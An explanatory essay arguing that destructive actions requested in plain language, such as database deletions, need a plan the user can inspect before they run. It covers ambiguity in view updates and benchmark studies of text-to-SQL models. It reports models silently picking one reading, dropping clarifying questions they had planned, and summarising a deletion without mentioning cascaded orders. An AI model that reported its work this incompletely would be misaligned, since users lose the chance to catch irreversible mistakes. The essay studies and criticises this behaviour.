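# Why destructive actions requested in plain language need a plan the user can inspect first

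## What stands between a typed request and a changed database?

A natural-language interface lets people operate a computer system by writing ordinary sentences instead of using menus or code. Researchers built the first ones for databases around 1970. One of them, Lunar, answered questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. When such a program misread a question, it gave a wrong answer but left the data unchanged. A sentence can now do more, because developers connect the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude to company databases, file systems, payment services and mailboxes. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for these developers, lists both checking the weather and refunding a lost order as tasks they might give a model.

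Checking the weather twice is harmless, but refunding an order twice costs money, and some actions do more damage. A *destructive action* removes, overwrites or sends something and is hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder, replacing a price list or emailing four thousand people. Some designers hold that before a system carries out such an action, it should show the user precisely what it is about to do, and wait. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what happens between the typed request and the operation, so it helps to follow one request from start to finish.

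### From sentence to command

An invented online shop has 10,000 customers in its database. On 6 December 2026, the owner types into the shop's assistant, "remove the customers who haven't ordered in the last year".

The model that receives this sentence has no direct access to the database. According to Anthropic's guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer lists in advance the operations the model can request, called tools, and the inputs each one takes. The model responds to the request with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and values for its inputs in a format that a program can parse. Ordinary software written by the developer runs the operation with those values and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or replies to the user. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead, and the developer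 usually sees those calls only once they have finished. A tool that writes to the shop's customer records would normally run in the shop's own software.

The request passes through five stages: the text, the model's interpretation of it, a command, its execution, and a report. The interpretation is the hardest to observe. Unless the model first reasons about what "the last year" means, it settles the meaning only when it writes a date into the command.

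Checks on the format of a model's call do not help much here. OpenAI offers a strict mode, which makes calls match the developer's specification, and recommends always switching it on. If the specification requires a cutoff date, strict mode ensures that the model supplies one, but it would accept either 6 December 2025 or 1 January 2026, whichever the user meant.

### What the command does to the data

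Most business databases consist of tables, with a row for each customer or order and a column for each fact about them. Programs read and change these tables using SQL. The SELECT command only reads rows. The commands that change data include INSERT, which adds rows, UPDATE, which puts new values in the chosen columns of every row that meets a condition, and DELETE, which removes every row that meets a condition.

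Vendors rely on the difference between reading and writing when they connect models to databases. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that accepts only read-only SQL, and Google Cloud also provides a general one. In the "Ask" mode of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for SQL Server, software classifies each generated query and blocks any that would write, though Microsoft warns that this filter is "not a security boundary".

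The owner's request calls for a write. On PostgreSQL, a widely used free database system, the model might produce this:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE last_order_date < DATE '2025-12-06';
```

The condition after WHERE determines which rows the command deletes. If the model leaves it out, the command deletes every row, leaving what PostgreSQL's manual page for *DELETE* calls "a valid, but empty table". With the condition, the command deletes only the 1,900 customers whose last order is more than 365 days old.

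The command also keeps another 700 customers whom the owner may have meant to delete. They opened an account but never bought anything, so their last order date is null, SQL's marker for a missing value. Comparing null with a date gives null, and DELETE removes only rows for which its condition is true, so these customers stay in the database. Yet they haven't ordered in the last year either, and a command to delete customers with no order since 6 December 2025 would have removed them too. A programmer might accept either command as a fair translation of the owner's request.

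The date is also ambiguous. An owner closing the books in December may well mean "since 1 January". That reading includes another 150 customers, who last bought something between 6 and 31 December 2025. They are presumably Christmas shoppers, and some may be about to come back.

Deleting a customer can also delete rows in other tables. Each row in the shop's orders table carries the number of the customer who placed the order, and a rule called a foreign key requires that number to match an existing customer. According to PostgreSQL's *Constraints*, deleting a customer who has orders usually fails with an error under the default setting, but a developer can instead declare ON DELETE CASCADE, which makes the database delete the dependent rows too. The manual suggests cascading when one thing is a component of another, as the lines of an order are, and blocking the deletion when the two are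 independent. An accountant would probably call an order independent of the customer's account, but the shop's developer chose cascading some years ago. The owner has no particular reason to know that deleting a customer will also delete that customer's orders.

With the cascade in place, the four readings come out like this:

| Who "hasn't ordered in the last year" | Customers deleted | Orders deleted with them |
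|---|---|---|
| Past buyers with no order in the last 365 days | 1,900 | 8,400 |
| Past buyers with no order since 1 January | 2,050 | 9,000 |
| No order in the last 365 days, including people who never ordered | 2,600 | 8,400 |
| No order since 1 January, including people who never ordered | 2,750 | 9,000 |

### When the change becomes permanent

Databases can hold changes back by grouping commands into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* gives the example of a $100 payment from Alice to Bob, which takes four updates because their bank branches' totals must change too. The program opens the transaction with BEGIN and makes all four changes final with COMMIT. If something looks wrong before then, such as a negative balance in Alice's account, the program can issue ROLLBACK to cancel everything since BEGIN.

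A program can roll back a command only if it first opens a transaction with BEGIN. Without BEGIN, PostgreSQL wraps each command in its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds. PostgreSQL also writes the changes to permanent storage before it reports a transaction complete. By the time any confirmation reaches the shop's assistant, ROLLBACK can no longer restore the 1,900 deleted customers. Transactions protect against crashes and half-finished work, but not against a mistaken deletion that runs to completion.

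PostgreSQL confirms the deletion with the word DELETE and a number, here "DELETE 1900", which leaves out the 8,400 orders. In *psql reports back wrong number of affected rows* (Moller, 2011), a thread on a PostgreSQL mailing list, a user described deleting one row and losing five more to the cascade, although PostgreSQL had returned "DELETE 1". Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's developers, replied that the count covers only the rows the command itself deletes. David Johnston, another participant, thought this the right design. He argued that if the total included 999 linked rows, nobody could tell a correct deletion from one with a botched condition, though he could see the use of a separate notice about the cascade. His position is reasonable for people who write their own SQL and know their own tables, but the shop's owner does neither. The owner sees only the model's paraphrase of the count,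 something like "Done, I've removed 1,900 inactive customers", which mentions neither the cutoff date nor the orders.

### The same request with a plan in between

The design just described, *one-shot text-to-action*, executes the model's reading of a request immediately, without showing the user anything first. Much of the research on turning language into SQL assumes something similar. Jiang and Xiao (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, observe that recent systems report their strong scores on the assumption that the database runs the generated queries directly, with no further constraints. They are concerned with access permissions, but the assumption also leaves no step for the user to check the query.

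In the other design, the model writes the same command, but the software does not run it immediately. The owner first sees an *inspectable plan*, a structured, executable statement of the intended operation that a person can read, correct or reject before it runs. The plan and its computed effects appear together on the screen as the *preview*. For the shop, the preview would show the cutoff date, the 1,900 customers, the 700 left in place and the 8,400 orders. An owner who wanted a shorter mailing list, and who needs those orders for the tax return, has a fair chance of noticing the 8,400 orders and stopping.

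The technical literature calls such a statement an intermediate representation, and it came into use for other reasons. The review *NLI4DB* (2025) describes it as a layer between the user's language and the database's that makes translation more accurate and lets one interface serve several kinds of database. The review also requires the layer to be unambiguous, so that it is easy to turn into an executable query. This requirement is meant to help the software, but it also helps a human reader, because a statement with only one meaning can't leave the date or the 700 open to interpretation.

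The idea of showing users how a system interpreted their request predates the current models. *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2019) describes how NaLIR, a database interface that Li and Jagadish published in 2014, asked the user to clarify ambiguous phrases and choose among its candidate interpretations before it wrote the SQL. NaLIR took questions, so a wrong choice gave the user a wrong answer.

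*AskDB* (Phan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a database assistant that applies the same caution to writes. It has one tool for SELECT and another for commands that change data. It classes every request as low or high risk, and the high-risk class includes all updates and deletions as well as vague instructions such as "clean up old logs". For high-risk requests, the assistant must stop, set out a step-by-step plan with warnings about the consequences, and wait until the user types something like "yes" or "proceed". Commands that drop or empty a whole table need a second confirmation. In the evaluation, a simulated user approved every request for confirmation with a standard "yes, proceed", which is a sensible way to measure how well the assistant works alone but doesn't test whether any of these safeguards catch mistakes.

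Commercial products have moved in this direction as well. Copilot's agent mode for SQL Server, which is still in preview, takes a goal in plain language and works toward it by running queries under the user's own login. Microsoft announced that every write in that mode would need the user's confirmation. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's author label it as read-only or destructive, and its maintainers (2026) report that the labels mostly serve to trigger confirmation prompts. Unlabeled tools are supposed to be treated as potentially destructive, but applications vary in how strictly they follow this rule. The maintainers add that companies want more labels, while developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed-off environment where its errors can do little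 damage.

The same problem arises in the shell, the program in which people type commands to manage files. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Achalla and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary shell use as a cycle in which the user develops a command, runs it, inspects the result and reverts it if it is wrong. The paper argues that when a model writes the commands, developing them becomes easier but inspecting and reverting become harder, because the user is further from the exact logic of what ran and may not notice a mistake until long afterwards. Its proposed remedy is mainly a better way to undo commands, with a summary of their effects after they run, so a reader can accept its account of the problem without concluding that users need a plan beforehand.

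### The case in five premises

The argument for putting an inspectable plan in front of destructive actions rests on five claims.

1. **Requests stay ambiguous.** After the model has used the request and all the context it has, a choice between readings sometimes remains. This is *residual ambiguity*, and in the shop it is the choice among four sets of customers.
2. **Misreadings are silent.** A wrong reading can run without error, and nobody reports it to the user. Such an event is a *silent misinterpretation*.
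3. **Some harm is permanent.** For certain operations no later step restores what the user had, or none does at a tolerable price.
4. **People can recognise a wrong plan.** Users who see the plan before it runs will notice, often enough to matter, that it is not what they meant.
5. **The inspection costs less than it saves.** The time and attention that users spend on plans, including the many correct ones, come to less than the losses they avert.

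If all five hold for some class of actions, a system that performs those actions should show the user its plan and wait for an answer before acting. None of the five has to hold everywhere. A shop assistant that looks up opening hours needs no plan, and most requests can be clear without weakening the argument.

A reader can accept some of these claims and still reject the conclusion. Ambiguity, silence and permanence together create a hazard, but the best remedy could still be a nightly backup or an assistant without permission to delete anything. Inspection is the right remedy only if people recognise wrong plans and the benefit of checking justifies the effort. Both conditions depend on users, who are often in a hurry, and a more capable model does not automatically satisfy either. The argument also assumes something the list leaves out, that the software will run exactly what it showed.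 An owner who approves the deletion of 1,900 customers has gained very little if the model then writes a new command with a different date in it.

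## Why can one clear request mean several different changes?

The shop's owner could have removed one ambiguity by typing a date. Careful wording does not always help, though, and researchers had a good example of this decades before language models. Davidson and Kaplan (1983), in *Natural Language Access to Data Bases*, imagined a company that keeps its staff records in two tables. One lists each employee's department, along with a salary:

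| Employee | Department |
|---|---|
| Adams | Inventory |
| White | Marketing |
| Brown | Sales |
| Smith | Sales |
| Pullum | Sales |

The other lists each department's manager:

| Department | Manager |
|---|---|
| Sales | Jones |
| Marketing | Baker |
| Inventory | Fisher |

A user asks for a list of employees and their managers and gets five names, each with a manager. The user then types "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker", and the system replies "Done." When the user asks for the average salary of Jones's employees, the answer is $0, because Jones no longer has any. A new list shows that Smith and Pullum now report to Baker too.

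Nothing in the sentence is vague. The trouble lies in the tables, where no column records who Brown's manager is. Brown belongs to a department, and the department has a manager. A program can therefore carry out the request with either of these commands:

```sql
-- Brown moves to Marketing, which Baker runs
UPDATE employees SET department = 'Marketing' WHERE employee = 'Brown';

-- Baker takes over Sales
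UPDATE departments SET manager = 'Baker' WHERE department = 'Sales';
```

The imagined system put Baker in charge of Sales. Each command changes exactly one row, so PostgreSQL would respond to either with "UPDATE 1". The list of managers shows the difference:

| Employee | Manager before | If Brown moves to Marketing | If Baker takes over Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Fisher | Fisher | Fisher |
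| White | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Brown | Jones | Baker | Baker |
| Smith | Jones | Jones | Baker |
| Pullum | Jones | Jones | Baker |

The user had little way to predict this, because departments did not appear in the list and the user may not know that the database connects employees to managers through them.

### Why questions escape the problem

Database specialists call a list like this a view, a table the system computes from stored tables. Davidson and Kaplan treat the user's whole picture of the data as a view. If D is the stored data and F is the function that computes the view, the user sees F(D). Here F looks up the manager of each employee's department and then drops the department column.

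To answer a question about the list, the system only has to compute F(D), and a function has one value for each input. An update runs in the opposite direction. The user asks for a change u to the list, and the system has to find a new state of the stored data, D′, such that

F(D′) = u(F(D)).

Because F discards information, several databases can produce the same list. There are also lists that no permissible database can produce. For a given list, the inverse of F may therefore have many values or none.

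Moving Brown to Marketing or creating a new department with Baker as its manager and Brown as its only member would satisfy the equation exactly. Putting Baker in charge of Sales would not, because it changes two other lines of the list. Davidson and Kaplan still count it as a candidate because it literally fulfills the request. They are right to keep it, since a user who has just heard that Baker is replacing Jones might well type the same sentence while thinking about Brown.

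Requiring an exact match can still leave more than one candidate. Tran, Kato and Hu (2019), in *Programmable View Update Strategies on Relations*, describe a view that merges two tables. When a user adds a row to the view, the system can insert it into one table, the other, or both, and the view looks the same in all three cases.

Davidson and Kaplan distinguish three kinds of troublesome update:

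- **Impossible** updates cannot be carried out at all, because of constraints the user may not know about. In one example, a user looking only at the Sales staff asks to change Smith's employee number to 103, which already belongs to Adams in Inventory.
- **Ambiguous** updates can be carried out in several ways.
- **Pathological** updates can be carried out only in ways that cause unwanted side effects.

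Database systems often reject changes that could be carried out in several ways. According to Crunchy Data's hosted copy of the PostgreSQL manual page *CREATE VIEW*, the system automatically accepts changes to a view only if the view draws on exactly one table or other updatable view, which rules out the list of employees and managers because it draws on two. Developers can also settle the choice in advance. Tran and colleagues let them program the rule for turning changes to a view into changes to the stored tables, building on Arthur Keller's earlier proposal to choose the rule through a dialogue.

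Rules written in advance work for views that are already defined, but people typing free-form requests make up new views as they go. And when a language model writes its commands directly against the stored tables, PostgreSQL doesn't refuse the change, because both UPDATE commands for Brown are legal.

### How PIQUE chose

Davidson and Kaplan built a prototype called PIQUE to make such choices sensibly. It handled an update in four phases:

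1. It inferred the user's current view from the questions and updates so far.
2. It generated candidate changes to the stored data that would literally fulfil the request.
3. It ranked the candidates, mainly by how little they disturbed that view.
4. It carried out the best candidate, offered the user a choice, or explained why the update was impossible.

The changes a request could mean depend on its wording. Suppose a ship called Totor lies in dock 12, and no other ship is in Naples. "Change Totor to Pequod" can only mean renaming the ship. "Change the ship in dock 12 to Pequod" could also mean bringing in a different ship, and "Change the ship in Naples to Pequod" could even mean moving another dock to Naples. PIQUE would rank that last interpretation low if the database's designers had marked dock locations as rarely changing.

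Candidates with no side effects on the user's view ranked highest, and PIQUE never ran a candidate that broke a database rule. The ranking counted every side effect a change could have, including those that would not occur with the current data. If Brown had been the only person in Sales, putting Baker in charge of it would not have changed anyone else's manager, but the next person hired into Sales would have reported to Baker. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term latent ambiguity for readings that give the same immediate answer but whose differences can matter later.

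PIQUE moved Brown to Marketing without asking the user anything, since that could not change any other line of the list. It did ask when the ranking produced no winner. In another example, Lasker was the vice president over Sales and Inventory, while Kline and Hannan shared Marketing and Advertising. The user typed "Replace Lasker with Kline as VP in charge of the Sales dept". PIQUE could give Kline all of Lasker's division, including Inventory, or move Sales into Kline and Hannan's division, which would put Hannan over Sales as well. It described both side effects in terms of the list the user had already seen and asked which the user preferred. If the user could not choose, it abandoned the update.

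PIQUE's own sample data shows a serious weakness in the ranking. In that data, Sales is in San Francisco, and Marketing is in Los Angeles under a different division. PIQUE reported that moving Brown had no side effects because the user had asked only about managers, but the move also changed Brown's location and vice presidents. By the same standard, a shop owner who had looked only at customers would not be told about 8,400 deleted orders.

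Davidson and Kaplan did not expect the heuristics to be right every time. The user might have meant that Brown was to be fired and that Baker was hiring someone else named Brown. They doubted any program would handle such a case correctly, and thought the best it could probably do was give the user enough feedback to discover the error.

### Other choices hidden in a write

Ambiguity can also come from the wording, missing definitions or messy data. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests database assistants on inserts, updates and deletions as well as questions, with ambiguities of all these kinds deliberately added. Some concern the user's intent. For example, "recent" doesn't specify a time period, "status" could refer to an account or a login, and in "Get orders for customers from 2020" the year could describe the orders or the customers. Others arise after the goal is clear,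 when the program has to decide how to round a number, rank a tie or treat a missing value.

Huo and colleagues consider these implementation choices less disruptive than unclear intent, which is reasonable for a report whose average might be slightly off. In the shop, however, how missing values are treated determines whether 700 people who never ordered keep their accounts.

Updates also raise choices that questions do not, such as whether a new value should replace the old one or be added to it. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes how a system called Ask handled two similar statements about a ship, the Tokyo Maru. When the user said its home port was Hong Kong, Ask replaced Yokohama, but when the user said its cargo was coal, Ask added coal to the grain already on record. Ask followed the rule that a ship has one home port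 but can carry several cargoes, and it reported each change after making it. The rule is sensible, but keeping the grain on record would be wrong if the ship had just unloaded it.

"Remove" is also ambiguous. *Making View Update Strategies Programmable* (2018) points out that a system can take a row out of a filtered view by deleting it or by changing the value that put it there. If the shop's customer list showed only accounts marked as active, the assistant could remove customers by marking them inactive, which would keep all their orders. With two ways to remove customers and four possible sets of customers, the request could mean eight different changes. An early version of PIQUE would have considered only the deletions, because Kaplan and Davidson, in *Interpreting Natural Language Database Updates*, assumed that a request to delete must delete stored data.

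### The lowest possible error

Context will settle some of these choices. Whatever remains is the residual ambiguity, and it sets a minimum error rate for every one-shot system.

Brown's case has a further reading that PIQUE did not generate, in which Jones and Baker are swapping jobs. Suppose that, given everything the model knows, there is a probability of 0.6 that the user wants to move Brown, 0.25 that Baker is taking over Sales, and 0.15 that the managers are swapping. A one-shot system has to commit itself. If it moves Brown, it will be wrong 40% of the time, and the other readings would make it wrong 75% or 85% of the time. Choosing at random does not help. A system that picks reading *i* with probability qᵢ is right with probability q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …, which is an average of the p's and so cannot exceed the largest of them. Hence

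lowest possible error = 1 − max(p₁, p₂, …).

Nahum and colleagues include this quantity, under the name variation ratio, among their measures of how ambiguous a request is.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. A cautious system might choose a less likely reading because a mistake would do less damage, but it would then be wrong more often. For example, it might mark customers inactive when the owner wanted them deleted. Asking the model to check its work, or a second model to review it, can catch slips, but neither model can do better than the limit without more information about what the user meant.

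A confirmation can do better than it, because the user has that information. If the system shows the plan to move Brown, a user who judges it correctly accepts it in 60% of cases and stops it in the other 40%. If the system responded to a refusal by putting Baker in charge of Sales without asking again, it would still be wrong in 15% of all cases. A further question would remove those errors too. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) builds on this idea by valuing a question by how much its answer should reduce the uncertainty.

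The benefit of showing a plan depends on how carefully users check it. Users who catch only half of the wrong plans would still let a wrong change through in 20% of cases, and those who approve every plan would let one through in 40%.

### Would more context remove the ambiguity?

Better models and richer context weaken this argument, perhaps a great deal. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) observes that the setting of a question narrows its plausible interpretations. An assistant with access to the company's email might find a message saying that Brown starts in Marketing on Monday, which might raise the probability of the most likely interpretation from 0.6 to 0.99. The minimum error would then be 1%, so a company that makes 5,000 such changes a year could still expect at least 50 wrong ones. For easily corrected records, that may be acceptable if it avoids interrupting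 anyone.

However, a better model and more context help in different ways. Nahum and colleagues separate uncertainty caused by gaps in a model's knowledge, which a better model or a search can reduce, from uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input, which calls for clarification. Two companies could have identical tables and emails, and a user at each could type the same sentence about Brown, one meaning to move Brown and the other to replace Jones. A program that always gives the same response to the same input will be wrong at one of the companies, however capable it is. To distinguish the two cases, it needs access to a recorded fact that differs between them. Often nobody has recorded one, because the request is the first record of a new decision.

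Users who receive only the result also have little chance to supply the missing fact. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) notes that systems typically act on the most probable interpretation, leaving people unaware of the others. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) found current models making such choices on read-only queries without telling the user.

### When the user has not decided

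The calculation assumes the user had one of the readings in mind, but the shop's owner may never have thought about people who opened an account and bought nothing. If so, no amount of context can reveal what the owner meant, because the owner has not yet made the choice. Either treatment is fine if the owner does not care about those 700 accounts, but an owner who forgot about them might care a good deal when reminded.

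Tests of clarifying questions tend to leave out this case. Huo and colleagues gave each ambiguity they added to BIRD-INTERACT exactly one correct resolution, and the simulated user answers from a reference solution. They acknowledge that real users may have only vague goals when they make a request.

A preview can help an owner who hasn't decided what to delete, as well as check a guess about what the owner wants. A line reading "700 customers who never ordered: kept" shows the owner a choice they had not considered while they can still decide either way. It may also influence the decision, since someone with no settled opinion could easily accept the proposed option. That is a good reason to keep those accounts unless the owner says otherwise.

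## Do current models notice these choices and report them?

If most wrong queries came from bad SQL, better models would fix them and the remaining ambiguity would be a minor problem. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors that remain when a model writes SQL very well. SQL experts first corrected training data from BIRD, a standard collection that pairs each database question with one reference query. The researchers then trained an open model, Kimi-K2.6, on this data by rewarding it for queries that returned the right result. The model got 93 to 94% of corrected BIRD test questions right, about the same as the score BIRD reports for people.

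The researchers then examined the failures on two versions of the same 498 questions, one with the original wording and one in which experts had also corrected the wording. For each question the model got wrong, they took its most frequent wrong query. This produced 64 cases from 43 questions, since a question could fail in both versions. Two of the researchers sorted the cases by hand and found that the model had made a real mistake in 20 of them. In the other 44, its query was based on a reasonable reading of the question, but the reference query used a different one. For "Fresno schools", for instance, the model chose schools in the city of Fresno, while the reference query used Fresno County.

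The figure of 44 probably overstates the danger. Twenty of those cases concern the form of the output, such as a ratio instead of a percentage, and most of them wouldn't affect a deletion. The people who sorted the cases had also built the model, so they had some reason to blame the questions. Still, ambiguity accounted for 20 of the 30 failures in the version with corrected wording.

These counts leave open whether the model had any sign that a second reading existed, because the test accepted only one query per question.

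### Three versions of one request

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published SpecBridge, a test of whether models notice these choices and report them. A response might omit a reading because the model can't compute it, or because the model can compute it but doesn't offer it, and SpecBridge separates these two cases.

Suppose a shop rents out one film at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, and somebody asks for the average rental price per day. The films cost $3 and $1 a day, which averages to $2.00. Dividing the average price of $6 by the average rental length of four days gives $1.50. An analyst could want either figure.

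A SpecBridge test has three requests that differ only in how they handle this choice. One asks for the average of each film's daily price. Another asks for the average price divided by the average duration. The third, the open request, asks only for the "average rental price per day". All three come with the same instructions to write SQL, state any important assumption the request doesn't settle, and add queries for other reasonable readings. Software runs the queries and checks the results, and a separate model judges whether the explanation mentions the choice.

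Xu and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. On the open film request, all four averaged the daily prices. Sonnet and Luna mentioned that there was a choice, but only Sonnet also supplied the other calculation.

To find realistic choices, the researchers looked at questions in BIRD and Spider, another standard collection, that a model had failed because of the wording. They then generated new tests on 12 databases, and 307 passed the automatic checks. Two of the researchers reviewed these without seeing any model's results and kept a test only if a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. They also dropped kinds of choice that the reference queries in BIRD and Spider almost always settle the same way. That left 204 tests:

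| What the request leaves open | Tests |
|---|---|
| Whether to average individual rows or the averages of groups | 61 |
| Whether to count rows or distinct people and things | 47 |
| Whether a cutoff includes values exactly on it | 42 |
| Whether to keep or skip missing values | 29 |
| Whether to return one tied row or all of them | 24 |
| Whether "without" means no matching record or some non-matching one | 1 |

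The models had little trouble writing SQL for the specific requests, answering between 80% and 98% of them correctly, depending on the model. They did much worse on the open requests. In tests where a model had answered both specific requests correctly, Sonnet returned both readings 58% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 48%, Haiku 31% and GPT-6 Luna 15%. Models mentioned the choice more often than they returned both readings, but still in only 38% to 70% of all 204 tests.

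In 72 to 94% of the cases where a model omitted a reading, the same model wrote a correct query for that reading once a request spelled it out. Better SQL skills could therefore have fixed only a minority of the omissions, so Xu and colleagues call most of them failures to report.

That label covers both a model that never generated the second reading and one that generated it but left it out. Being able to compute $1.50 when asked doesn't show that the alternative played any part in the model's response to the open request. But some failures clearly happened after the model had identified the choice. In tests where a model named the choice and could compute both readings, it still gave only one of them 10 to 65% of the time.

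Models did worst on ties, and none returned both readings in more than one of the tie tests. The choice is easy to miss because the SQL keyword LIMIT cuts a list off at, say, ten rows even if the eleventh has the same value as the tenth. Models did better on cutoffs, where the requests often gave a value "as the cutoff" without saying whether to include it.

Asking for SQL several times didn't reliably expose the alternatives either. Across 55 of the tests, five separate SQL-only attempts by the same model included both readings in at most 14 tests. A single Sonnet response with an explanation included both in 34.

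Some results are encouraging. When the wording had already settled the tested choice, each model raised it in at most one of 204 responses. The larger model in each family returned both readings about two or three times as often as the smaller one. Xu and colleagues didn't evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, which they used to write and judge the tests, and a stronger model might well report more.

### Why ordinary benchmarks hide the problem

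BIRD and Spider compare a model's result with a single reference result. A model gets full marks for picking the same reading as the question's author, even if it never mentions the alternative, and no marks for picking the other reading.

One BIRD question is "Who is the tallest superhero?" Two superheroes tie for tallest, but the reference query returns only one. Another question is how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts every matching row and returns 2,260, but there are only 55 distinct accounts.

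Xu and colleagues found that switching to the other reading changed the answer to 156 of BIRD's development questions, about one in ten. They confirmed by hand that both readings were valid for 79 of the questions they gave the four models. The models got 25% of these right under BIRD's scoring and 57% when either reading counted as correct. On 17 questions, all four models chose the reading that BIRD counts as wrong.

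The preferred reading also depends on who wrote the question. When a question asks for an extreme value, the reference queries by BIRD's and Spider's own authors return a single row more than 90% of the time. For questions that Spider imported from two older collections, the reference queries do so in only 21 of 247 cases. A model can improve its score by learning the habits of one group of authors, but this won't help a user with different habits.

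The same scoring can influence training. Zhu and colleagues' method rewards a model for matching the reference result and for following any supplied background knowledge. Neither reward encourages the model to tell a user about a second valid query.

### When the model can ask first

BIRD-INTERACT, the benchmark with deliberately added ambiguities and a simulated user, is closer to the situation in the shop. Its full set has 600 tasks, and 190 of them involve managing the database, for example by inserting, updating or deleting rows. Each task starts with an ambiguous request, then has a follow-up that may depend on changes the model has just made.

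The first results, from 2025, were poor. Huo and colleagues reported that GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in a structured conversation and 17% when it could decide when to explore the database and when to ask the user.

The data-management tasks were easier than the business analysis tasks. In the freer setting, GPT-5 solved 58% of the opening requests for data management, compared with 16% of those for business analysis. Huo and colleagues attribute the difference to the more standard patterns of data-management commands. They also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in the structured conversation when they gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained, so its difficulty was partly in getting the information.

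Newer scores come from Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, who tested Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks derived from BIRD-INTERACT. They kept only tasks that the model could solve when it received every clarification in advance. This left 171 tasks from the smaller set and 225 from the full one. The selection makes the scores much higher than those of 2025 and rules out a direct comparison, but it helps isolate errors caused by ambiguity. The model could ask the simulated user as many questions as it chose:

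| Outcome | From the smaller set | From the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, after raising every listed ambiguity | 33.9% | 31.6% |
| Correct, with at least one ambiguity not raised | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| Wrong, with at least one ambiguity not raised | 17.0% | 19.1% |
| Wrong, after raising every listed ambiguity | 8.8% | 13.8% |

More than half of the correct answers depended on an assumption the model hadn't checked with the user. These count as successes in an accuracy score, although they would have been wrong for a user who meant something slightly different. Most of the wrong answers also involved an ambiguity the model hadn't raised.

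Li and colleagues also found direct evidence of models identifying a choice and then dropping it. When they instructed the model to plan its questions in advance, it planned an average of 4.1 per task on the smaller set but asked only 3.3. After a few answers, it often went straight to writing the query. They then moved the list of questions into separate software, which blocked the final query until the model had asked or explicitly dropped each one. On the smaller set, planning alone reduced the share of wrong answers with an unraised ambiguity from 17.0% to 10.5%, and adding this enforcement reduced it to 8.2%.

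### Making the alternatives visible

Xu and colleagues also changed the procedure around the model, using a method called Decide-Then-Answer. The first call lists the possible readings and writes each one out as a complete request. If there is only one, a second call answers it. If there are several, the method answers up to four of them in separate calls. Software runs the resulting queries, drops any that fail and combines identical results. The user sees one answer with the others as alternatives.

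Using Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol, the researchers compared Decide-Then-Answer with a system that returns one answer and states its interpretation, which is how they describe current commercial assistants. The share of open SpecBridge requests for which Decide-Then-Answer returned every reading was 63 percentage points higher. On AMBROSIA, an existing benchmark of ambiguous questions, the gain was 29 points. Accuracy on clear requests did not fall overall.

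The 63-point gain is inflated because it comes from a comparison with a system limited to one answer, which can never return two readings. A single call that may return several queries is a fairer comparison. Against that baseline, Decide-Then-Answer raised the number of open requests with both readings from 64 to 78 out of 111 for Sonnet, and from 47 to 62 for GPT-6 Sol. It used about two and a half calls per request and still missed 33 requests with Sonnet and 49 with GPT-6 Sol. Even so, this is a useful improvement for a method that needs no new training.

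A second part of the method adds the user's choice to the request. Many systems respond to a correction by rewriting the whole request, which can accidentally change something else. Xu and colleagues instead kept the original request and added one clause, such as an instruction to divide the average price by the average duration. In tests with all four models, this produced correct queries 81% of the time, compared with 70 to 72% for two kinds of rewriting. The rewrites usually preserved the user's choice but lost another requirement, most often a formula, an output column or a link between tables. An owner who corrects the cutoff date in a deletion plan therefore has good reason to recheck the rest of the plan.

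*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, developed at the bank Capital One. One model call proposes the most likely reading of a request, and another must look for a different one. Software runs the query for each reading and keeps the alternative only if the results differ. For "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", the answer has two entries if the price applies to both and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. The user sees both results and chooses one.

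On 440 AMBROSIA questions, this method found every correct reading for 76%, compared with 59% for the same model with an ordinary prompt. A model trained specifically for the task reached 82%, but it always produced five queries, even for clear questions. When the models could see only the database's structure, Yin and colleagues' method did better, by 70% to 66%.

### From a wrong number to a wrong deletion

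Most of this evidence comes from queries that only read data. BIRD-INTERACT does include writes, but Huo and colleagues ran each task on a fresh copy of the database, so a mistaken deletion did no lasting damage. None of these experiments compares how often models report a choice before a deletion with how often they do so before a calculation. Models might be more careful with deletions, but that would need a separate test.

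The same choices also arise in deletions, because DELETE and SELECT use the same kinds of conditions to pick rows. In 98 of the 204 SpecBridge tests, the two readings returned different rows, so deletions based on similar choices would remove different records. In the other 106 tests, the rows matched but the values differed, which would matter if an update stored those values.

Some of the real mistakes that Zhu and colleagues found would also be worse in a deletion. In 12 of the 20, the model left out something the database's structure required, typically a condition that excludes invalid rows. One list of school codes, for example, included entries that were not schools. A user can easily ignore an extra row in a list, but leaving the same condition out of a DELETE command would delete that row.

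The biggest difference is whether a late report is still useful. An analyst who receives $2.00 with a note about the other method can still ask for the $1.50 figure, because the rental records are still there. If the shop's assistant deletes customers and then mentions that it counted from 1 January, the owner finds out too late to choose a different date. A model can therefore score well on reporting in these tests and still warn the user only after the damage is done.

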